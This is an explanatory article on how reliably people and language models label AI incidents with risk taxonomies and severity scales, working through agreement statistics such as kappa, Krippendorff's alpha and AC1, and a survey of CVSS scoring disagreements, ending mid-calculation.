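# How reliably people label AI failures with risk taxonomies and severity scores

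## Labels for AI failures and what it means for them to be reliable

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm, or nearly did. Researchers, regulators and companies collect these incidents and label them with a risk taxonomy, which is a fixed set of defined categories, and a severity score, which expresses how serious the harm was. A rater is whoever assigns the label, whether an annotator, coder, analyst, evaluator or language model. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same item the same label. Researchers in aviation and medicine were measuring it on accident reports well before anyone kept a list of AI incidents.

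Much of the evidence on AI failures concerns the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative and compiled by its editors mainly from press reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the criteria for inclusion. There must be a specific event with actual harm or a credible near miss, and the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors attach source documents to each numbered incident, from a single article to dozens, but do not rule on whether the allegations are true. Anyone who later labels the incident is therefore labelling a published account of it, usually without access to the system.

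### One crash and its labels

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The AI Incident Database groups 25 reports of the crash under *Incident 4*. The entry has labels from several schemes, including a set that a language model assigned using categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The model classified the risk domain as "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" and the subdomain as lack of capability or robustness. For the cause, it listed the AI as the responsible entity, the intent as unintentional, and the timing as post-deployment.

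The other labels in the table below come from applying published definitions to the facts of the crash. The harm is physical because a person died. Its severity depends on the scale. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an early scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reserves "severe" for cases such as the death or near-death of a small number of people. A newer five-level scale, in a presentation on the website of the US standards agency NIST, places 1 to 99 deaths at level 3, "substantial", and reserves "severe" for larger losses of life, up to a million. Two careful raters who agree on every fact about Herzberg's death could therefore publish different severity labels if they use different scales.

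The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The tier depends on what the system is for, so a death does not by itself raise it. Software that drives a car performs a safety function, so "high" is the most likely choice, though a rater could fairly object that the Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation. The label is also hypothetical, because the Act did not exist in 2018.

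| What the label describes | Label for the Tempe crash | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Unordered category |
| Cause | AI; unintentional; post-deployment | Unordered categories |
| Harm type | Physical harm | Unordered category |
| Severity | "Severe" under CSETv0; level 3, "substantial", on the newer scale | Ordered scale |
| EU AI Act risk level | Probably high | Ordered scale |

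### Categories, scales and computed scores

Unordered categories have no distance between them, so if one rater files an incident under privacy and another files it under misinformation, we can't say they nearly agreed.

On an ordered scale, a rater who chooses level 3 is closer to a colleague who chooses level 4 than to one who chooses level 1, and some agreement statistics count such near misses as partial agreement. But the steps between levels need not be equal. On the scale in the NIST presentation, level 3 ends at 99 deaths and level 4 runs to a million, so an average of such ratings has no obvious meaning. Comparisons between types of harm are also doubtful. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described a severity scale for AIID incidents and declined to claim that a given level of financial loss, for example, equals the same level of physical harm. The charts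 that now display those ratings still let users sort incidents by the highest rating in any category, which treats the levels as interchangeable.

Some severity scores are computed from a rater's answers instead of being chosen directly. The main example is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security analysts use for software flaws. The analyst answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs a login, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Two analysts can give different answers and still get the same score, so matching scores may hide a disagreement. CVSS is not in the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*. It rates flaws that somebody could exploit, whereas the database's schemes describe harm that has allegedly happened or nearly happened. CVSS is useful here because separate organisations often publish scores for the same flaw. Each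 known flaw has an identifier, called a CVE. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes its own scores for many CVEs, as do many of the organisations authorised to issue CVEs (CNAs).

### Who assigns the labels

Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) first decide whether an event counts as an incident and whether a new article describes a new event or one already recorded. These decisions are also labels, and every later count depends on them. According to the AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*, two trained CSET annotators then classify each incident independently, a colleague reviews the result, and CSET checks a random selection before publication.

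Companies also rate their own failures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that the EU AI Act requires developers and deployers to report "serious" incidents, so someone inside the company has to decide which incidents are serious. Unlike a CSET annotator, that person has a stake in the decision.

Language models now do much of the large-scale labelling. The tool that Mylius described makes two passes over each incident. In one, a model summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns the risk domain and cause. In the other, a model rates severity from a structured list of the harms alone, because Mylius found that commentary in the original articles contributed to misclassifications. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision so that a person can trace mistakes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10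 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to classify 6,639 incidents against a list of security risks, with an "out of scope" category for events that fit none of them. Most of the incidents came from vulnerability databases and were written like engineering notes, while 342 came from a collection of news summaries. The classifiers handled the two kinds of text differently, so a result on technical advisories may not apply to journalism.

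### The labelling schemes that recur

CSET designed its harm taxonomy to separate AI harm from other harm and to describe it in terms that policy researchers can use. A case qualifies when an entity experienced harm that can be linked directly to an AI system's behaviour. Some AIID incidents don't meet this definition, so CSET's charts show separate counts for all incidents and for those that qualify. Annotators then record details such as the sector, the basis of any unequal treatment, and how much human oversight the system had.

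The early version, CSETv0, also included an overall severity rating with five levels: negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical. The rating counted near misses as well as actual harm, so a fatal crash and one that almost killed somebody could get the same rating. In the AIID's tallies for 100 incidents under this scheme, eight incidents involved a loss of life, but only six were rated "severe" and at most one "critical", since 93 were rated lower or "unclear". At least one fatal incident therefore seems to have a lower rating than the written definition calls for, or no clear rating. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, which sets out the framework behind the later version, leaves severity for future editions.

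The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is for engineers who want to know what went wrong technically. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, linked three lists: what the system was trying to do, how its developers built it, and which technical faults led to the harm. In their worked example, Facebook's software translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to an arrest. The annotator can tell from the news story that the goal was translation, but has to infer the method. To do this, the annotator looks at what systems with the same goal used in earlier incidents, and draws on expert knowledge to infer a likely method and then a likely fault. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential" and ties it to a passage in the reports.

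In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential", and annotators listed nearly four technical causes per incident. The annotators were candid about how little outsiders know, but such uncertain labels make reliability harder to measure because annotators consult earlier labels as they work. If later labels match earlier ones, annotators may have reached the same conclusion from the evidence or copied an early guess.

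MIT's two taxonomies are broader. Their compilers merged classifications from existing documents about AI risk. The causal taxonomy covers the entity responsible, intent and timing. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, including discrimination, privacy and malicious use, with 23 subdomains in the version Mylius used and 24 in the latest. These categories suit a paper that describes a risk in general terms. A news story about one event may fit several domains, but raters applying the scheme to incidents have to choose one.

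The domain taxonomy classifies kinds of risk but not the size of a loss, so Mylius added a severity scale based on CSET's categories of harm. The current version, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 categories, including physical harm, financial loss and, more recently, psychological harm. Each incident is rated in every category on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Raters also use "negligible" when the reports mention no harm of that type, so a "negligible" rating can mean either that little harm occurred or that no journalist wrote about it.

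### Reliability and validity

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters agree on the same item, and intra-rater reliability is how closely one rater's repeated ratings of the same item agree. A rater may be perfectly consistent and still disagree with everyone else. To measure intra-rater reliability, a person usually rates the item again after a gap, while a language model can be given the same instructions again. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) ran the same instructions three times for each incident.

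A label is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture, and agreement between raters does not establish that. The day after the Tempe crash, Quartz reported that the car had hit a woman "at a crosswalk", but later local coverage placed the collision mid-block. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) cited investigators' documents showing that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. Two raters coding where the victim was crossing from the Quartz article alone would both write "crosswalk" and both be wrong. The mistake would matter because a car that fails to recognise somebody at a crosswalk has a different fault from one with no provision for people crossing elsewhere. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise an incident, or even remove it, when later reporting undermines a central claim, for example when a forensic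 report turns out to be a forgery.

Agreement among language models calls for the same caution, perhaps more, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The OWASP analysis treats consensus among its three models as a sign of confidence and describes the classifier as a measuring instrument, "not ground truth". Its researchers could check the classifier's precision by hand only on the security incidents.

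Raters can disagree without being careless. The Tempe crash is labelled post-deployment, and the field description on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page ties that label to use by end users and not only by developers. Uber had developed the car and was still testing it with its own operator in the driver's seat, so one rater could reasonably answer "pre-deployment". Another could answer "post-deployment" because the car killed a member of the public on a public road, and because Atherton and McGregor's definition of a deployer includes whoever operated the system in a real-world setting. Both would have read the case correctly. A rule that road tests count as deployment would be useful because the raters would agree next time, but it would settle only a question of wording and wouldn't add to what anyone knows about the crash.

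It is harder to say who caused the collision. MIT's scheme has the rater name the entity that the reports present as the main cause. Police said the operator had been streaming a television show until about the time of the collision, and later recommendations from US crash investigators at the NTSB deal with both operator inattentiveness and the testing of automated vehicles. A rater could therefore defend either "human" or "AI". CSETv0 instead lets raters select several causal factors, and all three that it offers arguably fit: the software did not do what its designers intended, it could not cope with its surroundings, and the person monitoring it did not step in.

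The MIT team gives similar reasons for disagreement between its own reviewers: differences in experience, incomplete reports, and categories that require judgement. More training may help with differences in experience, but it cannot supply facts that the reports leave out.

### How people use the counts

Most readers see totals rather than the label on a single incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* introduces the AI Incident Tracker, which applies the MIT taxonomies, the severity scale and the EU tiers to 1,600 AIID incidents and charts the results. It reports that about half of reported incidents were intentional, that 26% would be high risk under the EU AI Act, and that 5% would fall in the unacceptable tier and be "therefore prohibited". Both the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used the tracker's output.

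That 5% figure rests on roughly 80 decisions by a language model about where a legal boundary lies, each based on what the press reported. The initiative asks readers to treat the patterns as indicative, and TIME told its readers that the approach had "yet to be fully validated". Atherton and McGregor warn against reading incident counts as safety rates, mainly because press coverage favours rich countries, prominent companies and spectacular events. Their warning concerns which incidents enter the database. Unreliable labels are a separate source of error, which would remain even if the database included every AI failure.

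The initiative's main reassurance is that its classifier agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. This is reassuring only to the extent that the two experts agree.

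## How agreement between raters is calculated

The simplest measure of agreement between two experts is percent agreement, which is the number of incidents they labeled the same way divided by the number they both rated. It is easy to check, but the same percentage can mean different things depending on how many labels there are to choose from. Two raters who toss coins to choose between "severe" and "not severe" will match on about half of the incidents. If they pick at random from MIT's seven risk domains, they will match on about one in seven. So 60% agreement would be poor for the severity question and fairly good for the domains. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, also pointed out that 0% agreement does not indicate an absence of reliability, because independent raters would almost never disagree on every item.

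Every agreement statistic assumes that the raters worked independently. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that agreement is deceptively high when raters discuss the instructions or settle their doubts by consensus. Consensus may produce a better label, but it isn't evidence of reliability. The GMF annotators consult earlier labels, so they don't work independently either.

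### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and unordered categories. It compares the agreement they reached with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed proportion of agreement. Pe is the proportion expected if the two raters' decisions were independent but each rater still used every category as often as they actually did. Pe is calculated by multiplying the proportions of items that the two raters put in each category, then adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when Po equals Pe, and negative when Po is less than Pe.

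Suppose two raters sort 100 incidents into "severe" and "not severe" and agree on 90 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Each rater calls 50 severe | Each rater calls 10 severe |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "severe" | 45 | 5 |
| Only rater A says "severe" | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B says "severe" | 5 | 5 |
| Neither says "severe" | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement (Po) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
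| Chance agreement (Pe) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

When each rater calls half of the incidents severe, Pe is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. When each rater calls a tenth of them severe, Pe is (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

The lower figure reflects a real weakness, because the raters agreed on only five of the ten incidents that each labeled severe. The 90% is less impressive than it looks. Two raters who each flag only ten of 100 incidents can disagree on at most 20, so their agreement could not have fallen below 80%.

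### Giving credit for near misses

Cohen's kappa treats a disagreement between levels 3 and 4 of a severity scale exactly like one between levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it suits ordered scales. The quadratic version, whose weights *PrivDev* (2026) sets out, gives each pair of ratings this credit:

credit = 1 − (distance between the ratings / largest possible distance)²

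On a five-level scale, two ratings can be at most four levels apart. Identical ratings therefore get a credit of 1, ratings one level apart get 0.94, two levels 0.75, three levels 0.44, and opposite ends of the scale 0. The average credit then replaces simple agreement in both Po and Pe.

In this invented example, three raters score ten incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Incident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
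|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater C | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Raters A and B give the same rating to six incidents, as do raters A and C. Chance agreement is 0.20 for both pairs, so both have an ordinary kappa of 0.50. But A and B never differ by more than one level, while A and C twice choose opposite ends of the scale.

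Pairing every rating by A with every rating by B, regardless of incident, gives an average credit of 0.75. This is Pe, and it is the same for A and C. The average credit for A and B's ratings of the same incident is 0.975, so their weighted kappa is (0.975 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.90. For A and C, the average credit is 0.7875, so their weighted kappa is 0.15.

Researchers choose which weights to use. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, also describes linear weights, under which credit falls in proportion to the distance between the two ratings. With linear weights, A and B would score 0.75. The same ten pairs of ratings therefore yield 0.50, 0.75 or 0.90, and a published "weighted kappa" means little unless the researchers say which weights they used.

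Quadratic weights also treat the levels as evenly spaced, which is a strong assumption for a scale like the one in the NIST presentation. And a high value can hide a persistent dispute about one boundary between levels. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.912 for raters who scored the ease of access of AI models for geographic data. All their disagreements on that dimension were between levels 2 and 3. The researchers reasonably saw this as a small difference in calibration and resolved it by discussion. But if a legal duty began at level 3, this disagreement would matter most.

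### More raters and missing ratings

Incident databases rarely have the same two people rate everything. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and tolerates gaps. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between labels that different raters gave to the same item. De is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset, regardless of item. The calculation leaves out items with only one label, because there is no second label to compare.

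To calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the analyst chooses how to measure the difference between two labels. For unordered categories, the difference is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, such as CVSS scores, it can be the squared distance. For ranks, it depends on how many ratings fall between the two levels. In Krippendorff's example with four raters, 12 items and seven missing ratings, alpha is 0.743 if the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

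In a smaller example, two raters label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, or 60%. Because 14 of their 20 labels are 0, two labels drawn at random from the 20 would match about 56% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives an alpha of only 0.095.

With two raters and unordered categories, alpha is almost the same as Scott's pi, an older statistic that pools the raters' labels before calculating chance agreement. James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa instead, but kappa keeps each rater's category proportions separate. Hayes and Krippendorff object to keeping them separate because kappa can then be higher when the proportions differ, which is itself a form of disagreement. The difference between kappa and pi is often tiny. In an example from AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, two raters agree on 75 of 100 cases, although one puts 55 in the first category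 and the other puts 40 there. Kappa is 0.51 and pi is 0.50.

### Several labels on one incident

When raters can give an incident several labels, as the GMF annotators do with technical causes, a simple match or mismatch is too crude. The Jaccard index compares two sets of labels:

Jaccard index = labels that both raters chose / labels that at least one rater chose

If one rater marks an incident as physical harm and financial loss, and another marks it as physical harm and psychological harm, they share one of the three labels used, so the Jaccard index is 0.33. Researchers usually average the index over all incidents.

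The Jaccard index does not correct for chance agreement, and common labels can raise it. For example, two raters who never read the reports would average 0.50 if each marked every incident as physical harm and added one of four other labels at random. They would pick the same extra label a quarter of the time and score 1, and they would score 0.33 the rest of the time.

The remedy is to use the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the index, as the measure of disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha. The two raters who read nothing would then score about 0. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) describes two other distances that can be used in alpha the same way. MASI adds a penalty to Jaccard that is smaller when one rater's set contains all of the other's labels. Hamming distance counts every possible label on which the raters differ, so two raters who both leave out a label count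 as agreeing on it.

Whether leaving out the same label should count as agreement depends on the task. It is informative if the raters considered the label and ruled it out, but a long list of irrelevant labels makes agreement easy. In Menzner and Leidner's worked example, three annotators looked for 31 kinds of bias in four news sentences and never used 20 of the labels. Raw agreement was 91%. The chance-corrected figure was 0.232, 0.903 or 0.828, depending on how the researchers defined chance. Removing the unused labels left the first figure unchanged but lowered the second to 0.646 and the third to 0.515.

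The researchers acknowledge that four sentences are far too few to judge those annotators, but the same problem could arise with the MIT AI Risk Initiative's 13 harm categories. Most of the categories will be "negligible" for any one incident, so raters could agree on most of them while disagreeing about the one or two harms that occurred.

| Statistic | Labels it suits | Example for AI failures | Raters |
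|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Unordered categories | Any single label, as a starting point | Two |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | MIT risk domain | Two |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Ordered scale | Five-level severity | Two |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any, with a suitable measure of disagreement | CVSS scores from several analysts | Two or more |
| Jaccard index | Several labels per item | GMF technical causes | Two at a time |

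### The dispute over rare categories

Kappa fell from 0.80 to 0.44 in the example above while percent agreement stayed at 90%. Many statisticians call this a paradox and want a statistic that behaves differently. Kappa can look odd in extreme cases. In the geospatial study, two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly all the scores were identical. The researchers also reported 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed on all 14. Strictly, kappa is undefined there, because the formula divides zero by zero when both raters put everything in a single category. Otherwise, perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

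The best-known alternative is AC1, from the statistician Kilem Gwet, who makes the case for it in AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*. Gwet's objection is that kappa's chance term treats every rating as if the raters had decided independently of the item in front of them. In practice, raters classify textbook cases for good reasons and guess only on hard ones. AC1 therefore tries to correct only for the guesses. Nobody can observe which ratings were guesses, so the formula estimates their share from how evenly the raters spread their labels. It has the same form as kappa, but with two categories the chance term becomes:

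Pe = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the average share of incidents that the raters call severe. If p is 0.5, Pe is 0.50, as it is for kappa. If p is 0.1, Pe drops to 0.18. A simpler alternative, the G-index, sets Pe at 0.50 regardless of how the raters label the incidents. The table compares the three measures on 100 incidents.

| Severe labels | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | G-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
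| 50 each, 45 shared | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 each, 5 shared | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 10 each, 1 shared | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 10 each, none shared | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

If two raters each picked ten incidents at random, they would share one on average, and their AC1 would still be 0.78. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, trace this to the chance term, 2 × p × (1 − p), which is the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. As a category gets rarer, that probability falls, so AC1 rises for the same percent agreement. They also give the case in the last row, where the raters agree as little as possible and AC1 is 0.76. This is hard to defend for severity labels, because most people who ask whether raters can identify severe incidents would not accept 0.76 for two raters who have no severe incident in common.

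*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared many coefficients on a million simulated two-by-two tables and favoured the G-index and AC1 over kappa. But it used the G-index as its benchmark, so AC1's closeness to the G-index is weak evidence that kappa is wrong.

Critics of kappa have a stronger case when they say that its value depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who knew the right answer but reversed one decision in ten at random. A kappa-type coefficient averaged 0.63 when a label applied to half of the items and 0.52 when it applied to a fifth. At the same error rate, their formula gives about 0.39 for a label that applies to a tenth. So if severe incidents are common in one database and rare in another, comparing their kappas is not enough to show which has better raters.

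According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Helena Kraemer and colleagues defended kappa against Gwet on this point, replying that it is hard to get a reliable result from any measure when the items are nearly all alike. This seems right for incident data, because a sample with almost no severe incidents offers little chance to find out whether raters can recognise one. The full table of which rater chose which label is the most useful thing researchers can publish, because readers can use it to see how many of the severe labels the raters shared and to calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

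### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often translate kappa into words using bands that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.01 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* is stricter. It recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.800, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.800. The agreement between the raters who shared five of their ten severe labels would count as "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but Krippendorff would advise against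 using their data at all.

Both sets of cut-offs are conventions, and no calculation shows that data become trustworthy at 0.800. Hayes and Krippendorff ask instead whether the remaining unreliability is tolerable for the analysis that follows. More error is acceptable in a rough chart of risk domains than in a decision about whether a company must report an incident.

Labels such as "substantial" and "almost perfect" also lose what meaning they have when researchers apply them to a statistic other than kappa. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters agreed on 91.2% of decisions about catheter use. For the same decisions, kappa was 0.630 ("substantial") and AC1 was 0.885 ("almost perfect"). Vach and Gerke say that nobody should apply these labels to AC1, but researchers still do. A reader who sees only "almost perfect agreement" should check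 which coefficient it describes.

### How many incidents are enough

All these figures are estimates from a sample, and reliability samples are often small. Suppose two raters agree on all 20 incidents in a sample. If their true disagreement rate were 14%, they would still have about a 5% chance of doing so (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the one-sided 95% upper bound on their disagreement rate is about 14%. With ten agreements out of ten, the bound is about 26%. It takes 29 out of 29 to bring it below 10%.

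The range is wider when the sample includes some disagreements. If raters agree on 18 of 20 incidents, an exact 95% interval for the true agreement rate is about 68% to 99%. If they agree on nine of ten, it is about 55% to nearly 100%. These calculations assume that the incidents are a random sample of those the raters will label later. If the researchers chose clear-cut cases, the true disagreement rate could be higher than any of these bounds.

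Kappa is even less certain when one category is rare. Suppose two raters label 20 incidents and each calls two severe, but only one incident is on both lists. Agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.44. If one rater also labels the other's second severe incident as severe, kappa rises to 0.77. If that rater instead relabels the shared incident as not severe, kappa falls to −0.07. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which had two annotators rate 20 items on ordered scales, describes the same instability, with small fluctuations moving kappa over a wide range and even below zero.

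Estimates of kappa can be imprecise even with a sample of 100. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.92 for the kappa of 0.80 in the first example. For the kappa of 0.44, the interval is about 0.16 to 0.73, which ranges from "slight" to "substantial" agreement.

Hayes and Krippendorff estimate the uncertainty in alpha by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing pairs of ratings and recalculating alpha each time. In their example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, with some ratings missing. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81, and the estimated probability that the true value was below 0.80 was about 95%. The interval may be too narrow, because the method draws pairs of ratings rather than whole articles, and several pairs can come from the same article.

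This is a practical problem because severe AI incidents are rare. At most seven of the 100 incidents tallied under CSETv0 were "severe" or "critical", so a random sample of 20 would contain only one or two. Researchers can deliberately include more severe cases, which gives a much better test of whether raters recognise them. But the kappa would then reflect a higher share of severe incidents than the database contains, so researchers would need to reweight the results before applying them to the whole database.

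## Experiments in which many people score the same software vulnerability

Software security researchers have had hundreds of people give CVSS scores to the same vulnerabilities, so a single changed rating affects the results much less than it does in a sample of 20 incidents.

### How eight answers become a score

An analyst using CVSS 3.1, a scoring system maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), answers eight questions about a flaw. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* lists numerical weights for seven of the answers.

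| Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV): from how far away can the attacker strike? | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC): does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR): what access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; Low 0.62; High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 if Scope is Changed) |
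| User Interaction (UI): must somebody else take part, for example by clicking a link? | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S): can the attack affect components beyond the flawed one's security scope? | Unchanged or Changed; the answer selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I) and Availability (A): how badly does each suffer? | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

The weights express expert opinion, as NIST (2022) notes, and not measured losses. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combine them in two parts. The first part is how easy the flaw is to exploit:

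exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The second part is the damage. It starts from a combined loss, L = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A), and then depends on Scope:

- Unchanged: impact = 6.42 × L, and score = impact + exploitability
- Changed: impact = 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)^15, and score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

The score is 0 if there is no impact, can't exceed 10, and is rounded up to one decimal place. A score of 0 is "none", 0.1 to 3.9 is "low", 4.0 to 6.9 is "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical".

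CVE-2019-20512, for example, is a flaw in the online course software Open edX. It allows reflected cross-site scripting (XSS), in which a victim clicks on a link prepared by an attacker and a trusted website then runs malicious code in the victim's browser. The NVD rated the flaw as exploitable over a network, with low complexity and no privileges, but only if a user takes part. It rated Scope as Changed, the damage to confidentiality and integrity as Low, and the damage to availability as None.

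L is 1 − (0.78 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.3916, which gives an impact of 2.727. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835. Impact and exploitability add up to 5.562, so the score is 1.08 × 5.562 = 6.007. This rounds up to 6.1, which is medium severity.

If an analyst changes only User Interaction in the NVD's rating, from Required to None, exploitability rises to 3.887 and the score becomes 7.2 (high). Changing only Scope, to Unchanged, lowers the score to 5.4. Changing only the confidentiality and integrity impacts, both to High, raises the score to 9.3 (critical).

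### Where 196 analysts split

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested how often analysts differ in this way. They first asked three experienced analysts which questions cause arguments at work, then had 18 others score some flaws as a trial. This led them to focus on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, which depend less than the other questions on knowing the particular software.

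For the main survey, the researchers recruited 196 people who were using CVSS at the time, through mailing lists, Reddit, personal contacts and the technology press, and randomly split them into groups of 97 and 99. Each person scored four of the study's eight flaws, in random order, from short written descriptions. Six of the flaws were ordinary vulnerabilities, and the other two were weaknesses that make an attack easier but do no damage by themselves.

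The team's published data, *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, list how many people chose each answer. The last column below gives the answer that Wunder and colleagues treated as correct, based on FIRST's worked examples.

| Flaw | Question | Answers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected XSS in Open edX | User Interaction | Required 73, None 24 | Required |
| Stored XSS in Open edX | User Interaction | Required 57, None 40 | Required |
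| Malformed PDF in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local 59, Network 39, Physical 1 | Local |
| Malformed image in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | Network 70, Local 29 | Network |
| Unchecked certificates in a banking app | Attack Vector | Network 66, Adjacent 29, Local 4 | Network |

In a "stored" XSS attack, the malicious code sits on the website and runs when anyone opens the page. Raters who answered None could argue that the attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to do anything, but FIRST's guidance counts visiting the page as interaction. The Acrobat flaw is similar because the PDF usually arrives over the internet, but the flaw is in a program on the victim's own computer. People can understand either attack and still answer differently because they disagree about a scoring convention.

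Raters did worse on Scope, which the researchers examined for five flaws. The share who chose Changed was 39% for each of the two XSS flaws, where it was correct, and 35%, 39% and 37% for the other three, where it was wrong. The answers therefore carried almost no information about the flaw, and one participant wrote that asking 10 people for their opinion gets you "10 coin tosses". A majority vote would have been wrong on both XSS flaws.

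The researchers marked five answers per person. In the group with the XSS flaws, all five questions had two options, so guessing would give an average of 2.5 correct answers. The group's average, calculated from the counts, was about 2.8, only slightly better than chance.

Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that uniformly random answers would produce. It was 0.25 for User Interaction on the reflected XSS flaw, 0.02 on the stored one, and 0.08 or less for Scope on every flaw. For Attack Vector it was 0.21 for Acrobat and 0.33 for Chrome, but 0.75 for the banking app, even though raters were about as divided there. They note that Network and Adjacent are neighbours on the four-step scale, so the coefficient counts a disagreement between them as small. The CVSS weights make the high figure even less reassuring,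 because the step from Network to Adjacent (0.85 to 0.62) is about three times as large as the step from Adjacent to Local (0.62 to 0.55).

One of the two weaknesses was a missing "HTTPOnly" flag, a setting that makes it harder for a malicious script to steal a visitor's session. Its ratings ranged from none to critical, and some participants objected that it wasn't a vulnerability and should score 0. The other weakness was a web interface that disclosed details of its server. One participant wanted it to score low and deliberately chose Physical as the attack vector to get that result, which defeats the purpose of computing a score from the rater's answers.

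### How often two raters reach the same severity band

For the reflected XSS flaw, 3 people's answers produced a severity of none, 3 low, 49 medium, 31 high and 11 critical. The chance that two people drawn at random from the 97 are in the same band is:

(3×2 + 3×2 + 49×48 + 31×30 + 11×10) / (97×96) = 3,404 / 9,312 ≈ 37%

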